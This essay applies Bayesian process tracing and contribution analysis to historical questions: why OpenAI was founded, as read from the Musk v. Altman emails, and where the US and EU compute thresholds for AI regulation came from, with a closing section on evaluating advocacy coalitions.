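Evidence that repeats earlier evidence also deserves less weight. If a press release quotes the rule, the phrase will appear there too, but it should not be counted twice. Fairfield and Charman therefore judge each new trace given those already counted. They recommend a logarithmic scale, like decibels for sound, so that the weights of successive traces can be added. The phrase adds about 13 decibels in favor of the memo, and a failed hoop test subtracts about 10.

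The prior is often the hardest number to defend. Fairfield and Charman criticise Bennett's treatment of a study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons after 1945. Bennett called the study's three explanations about equally plausible at first glance, but gave one a prior of 40 per cent and the other two a combined 60 per cent, instead of a third each. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratio so that readers can apply it to their own priors. For the odd phrase the ratio is 20 to 1, which raises a sceptic's probability from 0.10 to 0.69 and an agnostic's from 0.50 to 0.95.

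### Three accounts of how OpenAI began

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher hired from Google. Musk left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that the others had betrayed the non-profit's purpose. The dispute made many of the founders' private emails public.

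The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 and added testimony and more emails. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle the questions about OpenAI's founding mission, as Michigan Public (2026) noted. Musk said he would appeal.

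Three accounts of the founding correspond roughly to an idea, a few people and the resources that an institution needs. Each predicts different traces.

| Account | What should turn up if it was the main cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI risk, drawn from books and talks | Private discussion of the danger before the launch, and safety rules that would constrain the founders | Safety language only in publicity |
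| Relations and rivalries among a few founders | Plans built around particular friends and opponents | Little interest in who else was building AI |
| The pull of talent and money | A design that follows from hiring and fundraising | Founders or staff turning down better terms elsewhere |

On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk the email that started the project. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He thought Y Combinator could get many of the top 50 researchers by offering pay like a start-up's. A historian who held any of the three accounts would have expected such an email, so it is almost no help in choosing between them.

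### What separates the accounts

The strongest support for concern about risk as an explanation comes from the plans the founders made in private. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists an email from June 2015 in which Altman called safety "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release technology that might compromise humanity's safety. A laboratory that only wanted to hire well had little reason to restrict its own releases in this way.

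But Altman was writing to Musk, from whom he hoped to get $100 million. Someone who cared only about the money might also have stressed safety to a donor who worried about AI. The more likely that seems, the less the Safety Board proposal supports the concern account. If each of the three accounts starts with a probability of one third, and the proposal had a 0.4 chance of appearing if concern was the main cause and a 0.1 chance under either of the others, the probability of the concern account rises to 0.67. If courting a donor raises the chance of the proposal under the talent-and-money account to 0.3, the concern account reaches only 0.50 and the talent-and-money account 0.38.

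Musk's emails are harder to explain as a pitch, because he was the one paying. In one that became public at the trial, he called AI potentially the "biggest near-term existential threat" and added that "action should follow belief". He offered to give the laboratory time he would otherwise spend on SpaceX and Tesla. This is the nearest thing in the record to a smoking gun for concern about AI risk.

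It doesn't show where the concern came from. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and both met him in 2015. That passes a hoop test, but a weak one, since people who already worried about AI were likely to read the book anyway. The emails quoted above mention no book or talk. This omission counts only slightly against the account, because people seldom cite their reading to someone who has read the same things.

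Musk gave the jury a more personal explanation: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, a co-founder of Google, meant that Musk wrongly favoured humans over digital life. But the fuller version in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* begins with Musk asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his own account, then, he was already worried about AI when Page insulted him, so the insult can't explain the worry.

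The order of events also limits what this story can explain. Musk placed the exchange in 2015. If it came after 25 May, it can't have prompted Altman's first email, though it could still have made Musk keener to join. Musk also testified that after he recruited Sutskever, Page never spoke to him again. That break resulted from OpenAI's founding, so it can't have been a cause.

Emails that Musk wrote long before the lawsuit are better evidence of rivalry. He proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which he accused of a "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". By December he was writing to associates that DeepMind was moving very fast and that the non-profit form might have been a mistake. He seems to have cared more about catching up with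 DeepMind than about the non-profit form, which he later went to court to defend.

These emails are strong evidence against the idea that talent and money were the whole story, but they do little to distinguish rivalry from concern. Musk feared DeepMind because he thought whoever controlled it might come to control everyone. Brockman and Sutskever expressed both motives in 2017, when they wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. They then objected that the company structure under negotiation could make Musk a dictator instead.

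Talent and money explain some features of OpenAI very well. Days before the launch, Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. In January 2016 a correspondent warned him that giving AI research away might be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". These messages are close to a smoking gun that recruitment was at least one reason OpenAI was so open at first.

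Pay doesn't explain why researchers joined OpenAI. The founding team's first offers were $175,000 a year plus Y Combinator stock, and OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch to fend off counter-offers. Brockman recorded that one team member had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Even allowing for the stock, which was hard to value, researchers who wanted the most money had better choices.

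The evidence on the founders' motives is more mixed. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to (Quartz, 2026). But in November 2015 he had told Altman that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better, while another of his emails that month favoured an independent non-profit. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* quotes a March 2025 order in which the judge said that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. If they meant those commitments, personal gain is less likely to have been their motive.

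The record counts most clearly against the simplest financial explanation, that people founded or joined OpenAI for the pay. It supports concern about AI and rivalry with Google as real motives, but doesn't show which mattered more. It is only weak evidence that a particular book or talk was responsible.

### Missing records and interested witnesses

Much of the founding happened in conversation. The 2015 emails keep referring to phone calls, and when Altman brought up money in October, Musk replied "Let's discuss governance" without saying what he wanted. The surviving emails are also a selection, because OpenAI published some to defend itself and lawyers on each side chose exhibits that might help them win.

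Whether a gap in the record matters depends on how thorough the search was. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from Bennett and Checkel, in which feeling in your pocket for change and finding none is strong evidence that there is none. A historian who finds no mention of Bostrom in a set of court exhibits has weaker evidence of absence, because the exhibits include only the documents that lawyers chose to submit.

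Witnesses also have reasons to prefer one story. Musk's claim depended on OpenAI having a charitable mission, so he would probably have testified to noble motives whether or not he had them. OpenAI's lead counsel told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes", which counsel would be expected to say in either case. Statements that are nearly equally likely under every explanation do little to help choose between them. Musk's email doubting the non-profit form deserves more weight because it hurt his case.

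Private documents can also be written with an audience in mind. Brockman's draft announcement mentioned $100 million, and Musk told him to say $1 billion instead, to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever others did not give. The non-profit eventually received under $45 million from him and over $90 million from other donors, according to an OpenAI blog post summarised by Fortune (2024). People also misremember, whatever their motives. In 2023 Musk said he had donated about $100 million.

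### When more than one explanation is true

The arithmetic above treats the accounts as exclusive, so a gain for one is a loss for the others, but people can have several motives at once. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorsed work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations can also be compatible or overlap. When two explanations are compatible, evidence for one need not count against the other.

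Fairfield and Charman reply that a researcher can always turn overlapping explanations into exclusive ones by making each mixture a separate hypothesis. If a president's motive for breaking a promise could have been serving voters, profiting from corruption or both, they would list five hypotheses, ranging from almost entirely the first motive, through an equal mixture, to almost entirely the second. They concede that the line between "predominantly" and "mostly" is hard to draw. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett 2021) defends the approach against critics who doubted that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

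A hypothesis that combines several causes predicts more if it specifies how they fitted together. In a murder with two suspects, "both were involved" predicts very little, whereas "Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam killed him" predicts a message from Bertrand and Adam's presence at the scene. For OpenAI, a comparable hypothesis is that concern about AI gave Musk and Altman a reason to act, fear of Google made them choose a rival laboratory over some other response, and the need to recruit led them to make the laboratory open. Altman's first email fits this account closely, as it moves from the danger of AI to Google and then to the top 50 researchers.

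This hypothesis fits the email, but anyone could build one that fits after reading it. The TASO briefing advises that the more researchers modify a hypothesis, the more important it is to test new predictions, so that they don't explain away each anomaly with a "just so" story. One new prediction is that Altman also talked about danger in 2015 when he wrote to recruits and to donors who were not known to worry about AI. If he mentioned it only to Musk, that would support the talent-and-money account.

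A stronger criticism is that nobody can measure the chance that a man courting a donor would propose a Safety Board, yet the estimate of that chance lowered the probability of the concern explanation from 0.67 to 0.50. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers contain "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but think the exercise is still useful because it shows two scholars exactly where they disagree. Two historians of OpenAI, for example, may find that they agree about every email except the Safety Board one, and that they disagree about that one because they view Altman differently.

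That seems a fair defence of stating likelihoods, but not of treating them as precise. Numbers are most useful when a trace is far more likely under one explanation than another, since even rough estimates then favour the same explanation. Such traces are more common when the outcome is narrow. Several motives can explain why people founded a laboratory, but fewer explanations would predict a particular number in a compute threshold. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) used the same reasoning to judge each step in a programme's account of its own effects.

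### The path taken and the paths still open

A perfect record would show only how events happened. Even if the emails proved that Musk's worry about AI, his money and his phone calls all helped create OpenAI, Altman might still have founded much the same laboratory without him.

Some signs suggest that he could have. The proposal was Altman's, and his June plan named Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz as possible members of the governing board. Donors other than Musk eventually gave about twice as much as he did. In 2017, according to notes by Musk's aide Shivon Zilis, Altman said that Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

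Other evidence suggests that the laboratory did need Musk. His promise to cover the shortfall allowed the founders to announce $1 billion, and other donors may have given partly because he had. He testified that he recruited Sutskever while Google's founders repeatedly tried to keep him. On the day of the launch, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". An email in which Sutskever made his acceptance depend on Musk would strengthen the case, but Sutskever would still have been guessing what he would do without Musk, because he never faced that choice.

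## Where the 10^26 and 10^25 compute thresholds came from

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government when they were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. Six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels agreed that EU law would presume a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A paper by 24 researchers had offered 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold in July 2023.

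The wording and the lesser-known figures around the number are better evidence of where the threshold came from than the number itself, although the number seems to show an idea moving from a paper into law.

### What the thresholds count

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers in large tables. Training compute is the total number of those operations over the whole run. It is easy to confuse with the number of operations per second, and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) mistakenly described the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second.

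In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. By his figures, an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves 40 per cent of that, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. The same calculation gives $10.4 million for 10^25. These costs depend on chip prices, so the dollar equivalent of 10^26 will soon change.

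### Compute as a place to regulate

The idea of governing AI through computing power is older than either threshold. Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar who became Biden's special adviser on AI, described how he came to it in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He became convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as their training compute grows. In the summer of 2020 he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power. He entered the White House in 2021 with a small group who agreed with him, and they spent two years on the chip controls.

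Those controls already used a technical threshold, defining the restricted chips by their performance. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would now base the 2022 rule on performance density instead, the measure the administration adopted a year later. Officials who had been through that argument did not need to read a paper to learn that a rule about AI could depend on an amount of compute.

Researchers outside government were working on similar ideas. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a scheme for inspecting chips to check whether a developer had broken a limit on large training runs. A month later Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, suggested a reporting rule with numerical thresholds in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023). The rule would use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report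 large computing clusters, training runs and finished models. His examples were clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs using more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

How high a threshold the second example sets depends on its unit. The 2022 chip rule multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. If Matheny was counting the same way, 10^27 bit operations equal 6.25 × 10^25 ordinary operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.25 × 10^26 in 8-bit, so he would have proposed something very close to 10^26 more than two months before the July paper. His testimony doesn't define the unit, though. If he meant single steps inside a chip's circuits, his threshold was far lower, because one multiplication needs many such steps.

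### An example in an appendix

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences.

A regulator who adopted the proposal would have to decide which models it covered before anyone had trained them. Appendix A.4 discusses this problem without making a definite recommendation. The simplest option it lists is to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". A few paragraphs later, the same figure appears, marked "(say)", as the upper limit of a possible exemption meant to reassure small and academic developers. A footnote puts the compute cost alone of training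 at that scale at nearly or more than $100 million.

Anderljung and colleagues liked such a threshold because it is simple, objective and knowable in advance, and because a developer who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. They worried mainly that better algorithms would make models below the threshold dangerous, so they suggested lowering it over time by a formula. They also worried that someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further, and raised the idea of minimal requirements for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. The appendix included another option, which had no fixed number and covered any model likely to outperform the best ones already shown to be safe.

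The authors came from a wide range of employers.

| Kind of employer | Employers listed |
|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere For AI (the research non-profit of the company Cohere) |
| AI policy and risk groups | Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Convergence Analysis, Collective Intelligence Project |
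| Think tanks and foundations | Center for a New American Security, Brookings Institution, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation |
| Universities and research institutes | Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, UCLA, Virginia, Washington, Vector Institute |
| Law firm | Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld |

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations, and Shavit contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. No author listed RAND or the US government, and neither Matheny nor Buchanan appears in the long acknowledgements. A note on the first page limits what one can conclude from this. Some authors only gave feedback or attended a workshop, and being named does not mean agreeing with the whole paper.

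### Four accounts of one number

In September, Matheny's RAND colleague Alstott told another Senate subcommittee that developers of powerful models should have to protect them from theft, and that this duty could begin at 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The order came six weeks later.

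| Date in 2023 | Document | Line for models | Line for computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 AI chips |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues, appendix | 10^26 FLOP, as an example | None |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 10^20 operations per second |

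The 10^26 in the bottom row has at least four possible explanations. The drafters may have taken it from the paper. Officials who already knew the field may have chosen it themselves. Companies may have bargained for a threshold that none of their existing models crossed. Or it may have been the obvious round number above the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

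The match between the paper and the order does little to show which of the four accounts is right. Suppose that drafters who had never seen the paper were equally likely to pick 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27. They would have picked 10^26 a third of the time. Even if drafters who copied the paper always picked 10^26, the likelihood ratio would be only 3. If each account starts with a probability of 0.25, the match raises the probability of the copying account to at most 0.50.

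Even that is too generous, because the three powers of ten were not equally attractive. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and a run of 10^27 would have cost about a billion dollars on Clark's assumptions. That left 10^26 as the only round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the present one. If 10^26 had a 0.9 chance under each rival account, the match would raise the probability of the copying account only from 0.25 to 0.27.

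The appendix contained ideas that few drafters would think of independently, such as a threshold that falls by formula and lighter duties for open models just below it. The order included neither idea. It set fixed figures and told the Commerce Department to replace and update them. The drafters could have read the appendix and kept only its simplest suggestion, but the absence of the rest is weak evidence that they didn't work closely from it.

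The order's design looks more like Matheny's testimony. It used the same Korean War law to compel reporting, and it covered both training runs and clusters. Two proposals are much less likely to share that combination by chance than to share a power of ten. The similarity still doesn't show who influenced whom, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology in the Biden White House before they joined RAND. They may have been proposing in public what former colleagues were already discussing in private. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had brought Buchanan into government.

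Some evidence suggests a more direct route. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee wrote to Matheny in 2024, citing a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan and overstates some points. For instance, the senator claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but Alstott wanted independent assessments that could keep an unsafe model off the market, and the order only made companies report the results of their own tests. Still, the drafts would come close to settling who wrote the number down if anyone published them.

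Buchanan worked on the order, so he is the natural person to ask. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he describes the order as a more concrete version of the administration's earlier vision and says that the same people wrote its main AI documents. There and to ChinaTalk, he stresses that he considered computing power important before he entered government. In his account of those years, he names no source for 10^26. His account supports the claim that officials were able to choose the number themselves, a hoop test that the second account had to pass, but it doesn't show that they did.

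The main evidence for company influence is the set of voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. So three months before the order, the administration and the companies had already publicly agreed on a line just above the existing frontier. The administration also reused the commitments. Buchanan told CSIS that the G7's code of conduct, released on the day of the order, was "built heavily" upon them. Company researchers had also helped write the July paper, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists AI labs among the supporters of compute thresholds. This evidence makes it likely that companies were comfortable with where the line was set, but it doesn't show that anyone bargained over the exponent.

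The round-number account requires the fewest extra assumptions. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the idea of drawing a line just above that model was already familiar. People in the field also remember the measure as a shared idea. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, told KSL that the count of operations was "by general consensus" about the best measure available. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said it had emerged in "good faith" before the order.

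On this evidence, GPT-4's position on the compute scale explains the exponent better than any document, and several groups could have supplied that exponent. The four accounts are also compatible. Officials with long-standing views about compute could have asked RAND for drafts, wanted a threshold that the companies would accept, and found a published figure in Anderljung and colleagues that made their choice look respectable. RAND changed its unit from bit operations in April to plain operations in September, and the paper appeared in between. That is a small sign that the paper mattered, but RAND's staff might have dropped an obscure unit anyway.

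### The order's odder figures

The companion thresholds are less obvious choices, so a published source for one of them would be much better evidence than a source for the main threshold. One example is the 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. To use invented numbers, an independent drafter might have a one-in-ten chance of giving biology its own threshold, and then a one-in-four chance of setting it at 10^23. An earlier document with the same rule would then have a likelihood ratio of up to 40 in its favour. That would raise the probability of an account from 0.25 to 0.93, whereas a source for the main threshold could raise it to 0.50 at most.

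No such rule appears in the paper's appendix or in the two RAND testimonies listed above. Two of Alstott's six recommendations dealt with biology, but they concerned companies that make genetic material to order, and the figure he gave was a length of 50 base pairs. Judging by the documents in the table, somebody did further work between September and October, or had done it earlier without publishing it. That makes the officials, or outside advisers writing for them, a more likely source than the appendix.

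The biological threshold of 10^23 operations also fits poorly with a rule of taking the next power of ten above the largest existing model. In July 2023 a Chinese team described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or units of data. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training it took 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold in the order. Whoever chose 10^23 either did not know of that model or wanted the threshold to cover it. Scaling down Clark's calculation puts the cost of 10^23 operations at about $100,000, which a university laboratory could pay.

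The reasoning behind the cluster figure is easier to trace. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and at 40 per cent efficiency it needs 29 days. So the order's two main numbers fit together if the drafters wanted to know about any data centre that could train a reportable model within roughly a month. At the H100 speed that Clark used, the order's figure takes 50,000 chips, so the drafters did not simply convert Alstott's 10,000, which would deliver 2 × 10^19 operations per second. However, the match with a month of training was calculated after the fact, and the drafters may have chosen 10^20 simply as another round number.

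Powers of ten match by chance often enough to mislead researchers here. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that also use 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. A researcher who compared only the numbers might conclude that the Commission had copied the American rule on biology, but the two are unrelated.

### Why Europe chose a tenth of the American figure

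The EU added a compute threshold to the AI Act late in the legislative process. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no such threshold and no special rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, but applied them regardless of a model's size. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The deal negotiators reached on the night of 8 December had two tiers, with light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations fell into the upper tier unless its provider could show that it did not belong there.

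Negotiators from the Commission, the Parliament and the member states agreed on the final text in private, and the Act does not record who proposed 10^25 or why. Its definitions suggest a reason, since the upper tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. To include GPT-4, the best existing model, the threshold had to be below its estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25, and the nearest power of ten below that is 10^25. The American drafters wanted early notice of the next generation of models, so the nearest power of ten above GPT-4's estimate, 10^26, fit their purpose.

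This strengthens the round-number account, because one fact about GPT-4, combined with two different purposes, yields both thresholds, whereas copying from the appendix could explain only the American one. The two choices were not independent, though. European negotiators settled on their figure weeks after the order had shown that a major government would regulate by counting operations, and they may have borrowed the method while adjusting the number. The Act counts only floating-point operations, in which numbers carry a decimal point that can move, while the order also counted integer operations. If the European drafters had worked directly from the American text, they would probably have kept its broader wording, which closes a loophole.

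The figure drew criticism from opposite directions. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, called for a lower threshold that would cover more models. Clark thought 10^25 would already cover more than its drafters expected. He wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French start-up Mistral.

### A number without a stated reason

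In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker found no justification in either policy for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number. Hooker led Cohere's research non-profit and co-wrote the July paper with 23 others. If the thresholds had come from a calculation about danger, one would expect the policies or accompanying documents to show some of the working. The lack of any is what the round-number account predicts, but it is weak evidence because executive orders seldom explain their technical parameters.

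Hooker's larger objection was that compute is a poor guide to risk. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include that compute. Neither rule specified in enough detail which operations to count, so companies could stay under the threshold by choosing what to count. In mid-2024, no deployed model met the American threshold, and Hooker expected the European one to affect only a handful. She concluded from this that both governments were guarding against risks they had not described, while the harms she could document came from much smaller models. She proposed a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models,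 combined with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended thresholds in the same year, accepted that training compute is an imperfect proxy. They argued that it should serve as a first filter because a developer knows the figure before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability well enough to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the model itself should then determine what its developer has to do. On this view, a threshold doesn't need to mark the point where danger starts.

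The first-filter argument seems to me to describe the order better, since a company that crossed 10^26 only had to report. It fits Europe's rule less well, because a provider that crosses 10^25 must assess and reduce risks unless it rebuts the presumption. But the argument weakens any claim that a particular paper deserves credit for the number. If a filter only needs to be roughly right, several values would have worked, and the contribution worth tracing is the decision to filter by compute. Many people contributed to that decision, and by 2023 some of them had been arguing for it for years.

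### What outlived the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then the officials behind it had left or were leaving. The order's 10^26 threshold had already spread to other rules, with mixed success. A week before the revocation, the outgoing administration's AI Diffusion Framework had applied it to exports of model weights, the files containing a trained model. The new administration announced in May that it would rescind that framework too.

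In California, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in early 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. KSL reported that Wiener defended the threshold as a way to exclude models that people had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model. New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

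Both California bills use the executive order's exact phrase, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", whereas a drafter starting from the appendix would have written "FLOP". It is therefore well established that California took the threshold from the order. The pairing of 10^26 with $100 million, which also appears in the footnote in Anderljung and colleagues, is much weaker evidence of a link to that paper, because the dollar figure follows from the compute figure at the chip prices of the time, as Clark's separate calculation shows. The paper's influence on the order remains an inference.

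The state laws are close to a useful mixed case for separating the influence of ideas, people and institutions. States kept putting the order's definition into new laws even though the White House team had gone and the order had no legal force. So neither Buchanan's presence in government nor the order's authority was necessary for that. The order's earlier existence may have been, because legislators like to borrow a definition that companies have already learned to apply.

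This case doesn't separate the idea's influence from that of people and institutions, because others from the field were still involved. Aguirre's institute campaigned for Senate Bill 1047 and for other AI safety rules around the world, as KSL noted. A test of the idea alone would require a legislature that adopted 10^26 without any such group taking part, and neither California nor New York qualifies.

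The laws may also have lost part of the original idea. In 2023 the point of 10^26 was that no existing model had reached it. By 2025, according to outside estimates, the largest models had passed it, so the same figure in a state law covers products already on sale. Anderljung and colleagues had expected a fixed number to go out of date and wanted it to change with the technology. Legislators copied the number and mostly left the adjustment for later. Senate Bill 53 asks California's technology department to review the definition every year. The EU's Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and in 2026 people were still disputing how to do so. Raising the threshold would keep it near the frontier and spare smaller developers. But better algorithms let models below the old threshold do what once required far more compute, which is an argument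 for lowering it.

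## Contribution analysis and organisations' claims of impact

A funder deciding whether to renew a grant can rarely spend months tracing one number through a law, so evaluators who work for funders often use contribution analysis instead. They set out how a programme should have worked, then check each step and each rival explanation. John Mayne introduced the idea in 1999. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), he at first wanted only to help managers build a credible account from data they already collected. He later developed it for complex programmes, where he considered experiments often impractical or impossible.

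### Six steps and five conditions

Suppose a think tank proposes that the government should test advanced AI models itself and briefs officials on the plan. A year later a ministry sets up a testing unit. An evaluator following Mayne would take six steps:

1. Set the question. "Did the briefings contribute to the ministry's decision?" is narrow enough to answer.
2. Write the theory of change, which is the chain from activity to outcome with the assumptions behind each link. Here officials attend the briefings, come to think the ministry needs its own testers, and persuade the minister to pay for them. The evaluator also lists rival explanations, such as pressure from an ally.
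3. Gather the existing evidence on each link.
4. Assemble a first contribution story and look for its weakest points.
5. Seek further evidence on those points and on the rivals.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the previous two steps if necessary.

The first step in contribution analysis, setting the question, is harder than it seems. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, drew on five advocacy evaluations at the consultancy Itad and warned that funders tend to ask what influence their work has had in general, which is too broad. She also thought the method unsuitable for questions about return on investment.

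In 2011 Mayne set five conditions for a credible contribution claim. The theory of change must be plausible, the programme must have followed its plan, and evidence must confirm the key steps. The evaluator must also account for other influences and disprove alternative explanations. TASO's *Contribution analysis*, which draws on an earlier list of Mayne's, is more lenient about other influences, which may have contributed too as long as the evaluator recognises how much they mattered relative to the programme.

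None of these conditions requires a control group. Mayne argued that nobody can isolate a programme from its setting, and he came to treat it as one part of a "causal package", borrowing Mackie's INUS condition. The evaluator has to show that the package produced the outcome and that the programme was a necessary part of the package. The evaluator still has to reason about what would have happened otherwise, although Mayne concluded that the method involves no counterfactual argument. Calling the briefings a necessary part of the package implies that the rest of it would have failed without them.

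### A coalition for better foreign aid

In *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (2017), Kane, Levine and colleagues described five cases in which they had used the method on advocacy in American state and national politics. Levine's firm also led an evaluation of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition formed in 2008 to make American foreign aid more effective. The evaluation covered the coalition's first eight years and four policy outcomes, including PPD-6, a directive on global development that President Obama signed in 2010.

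In a talk also called *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, Kane and Levine (2018) asked separately how, and how much, MFAN contributed to the president issuing the PPD-6 directive, to its content, and to the changes that followed from it. Separating these questions is useful because a coalition might supply half of a directive's text without affecting whether the president issues it.

The evaluators gathered evidence through extensive surveys and interviews. In *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, Kane, Levine and colleagues describe how they use such evidence to draw up timelines of meetings, press work, research and position papers, which they compare with the moments when the policy moved. They start with the people closest to the advocacy and then try to reach policymakers. Levine named three kinds of rival explanation that the team would test in such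 a case: advocacy by other organisations, outside events that created an opening, and policymakers acting on their own views.

For PPD-6, the last of these is hard to separate from MFAN's influence. Gayle Smith, who had co-chaired the coalition, joined the National Security Council staff in 2009 and led work on the review behind the directive. The coalition deserves some credit for what she did in office if she learned her views there, but it may have added little if she helped to found it because she already held them. Saif Khan's move from CSET to the White House raises the same difficulty.

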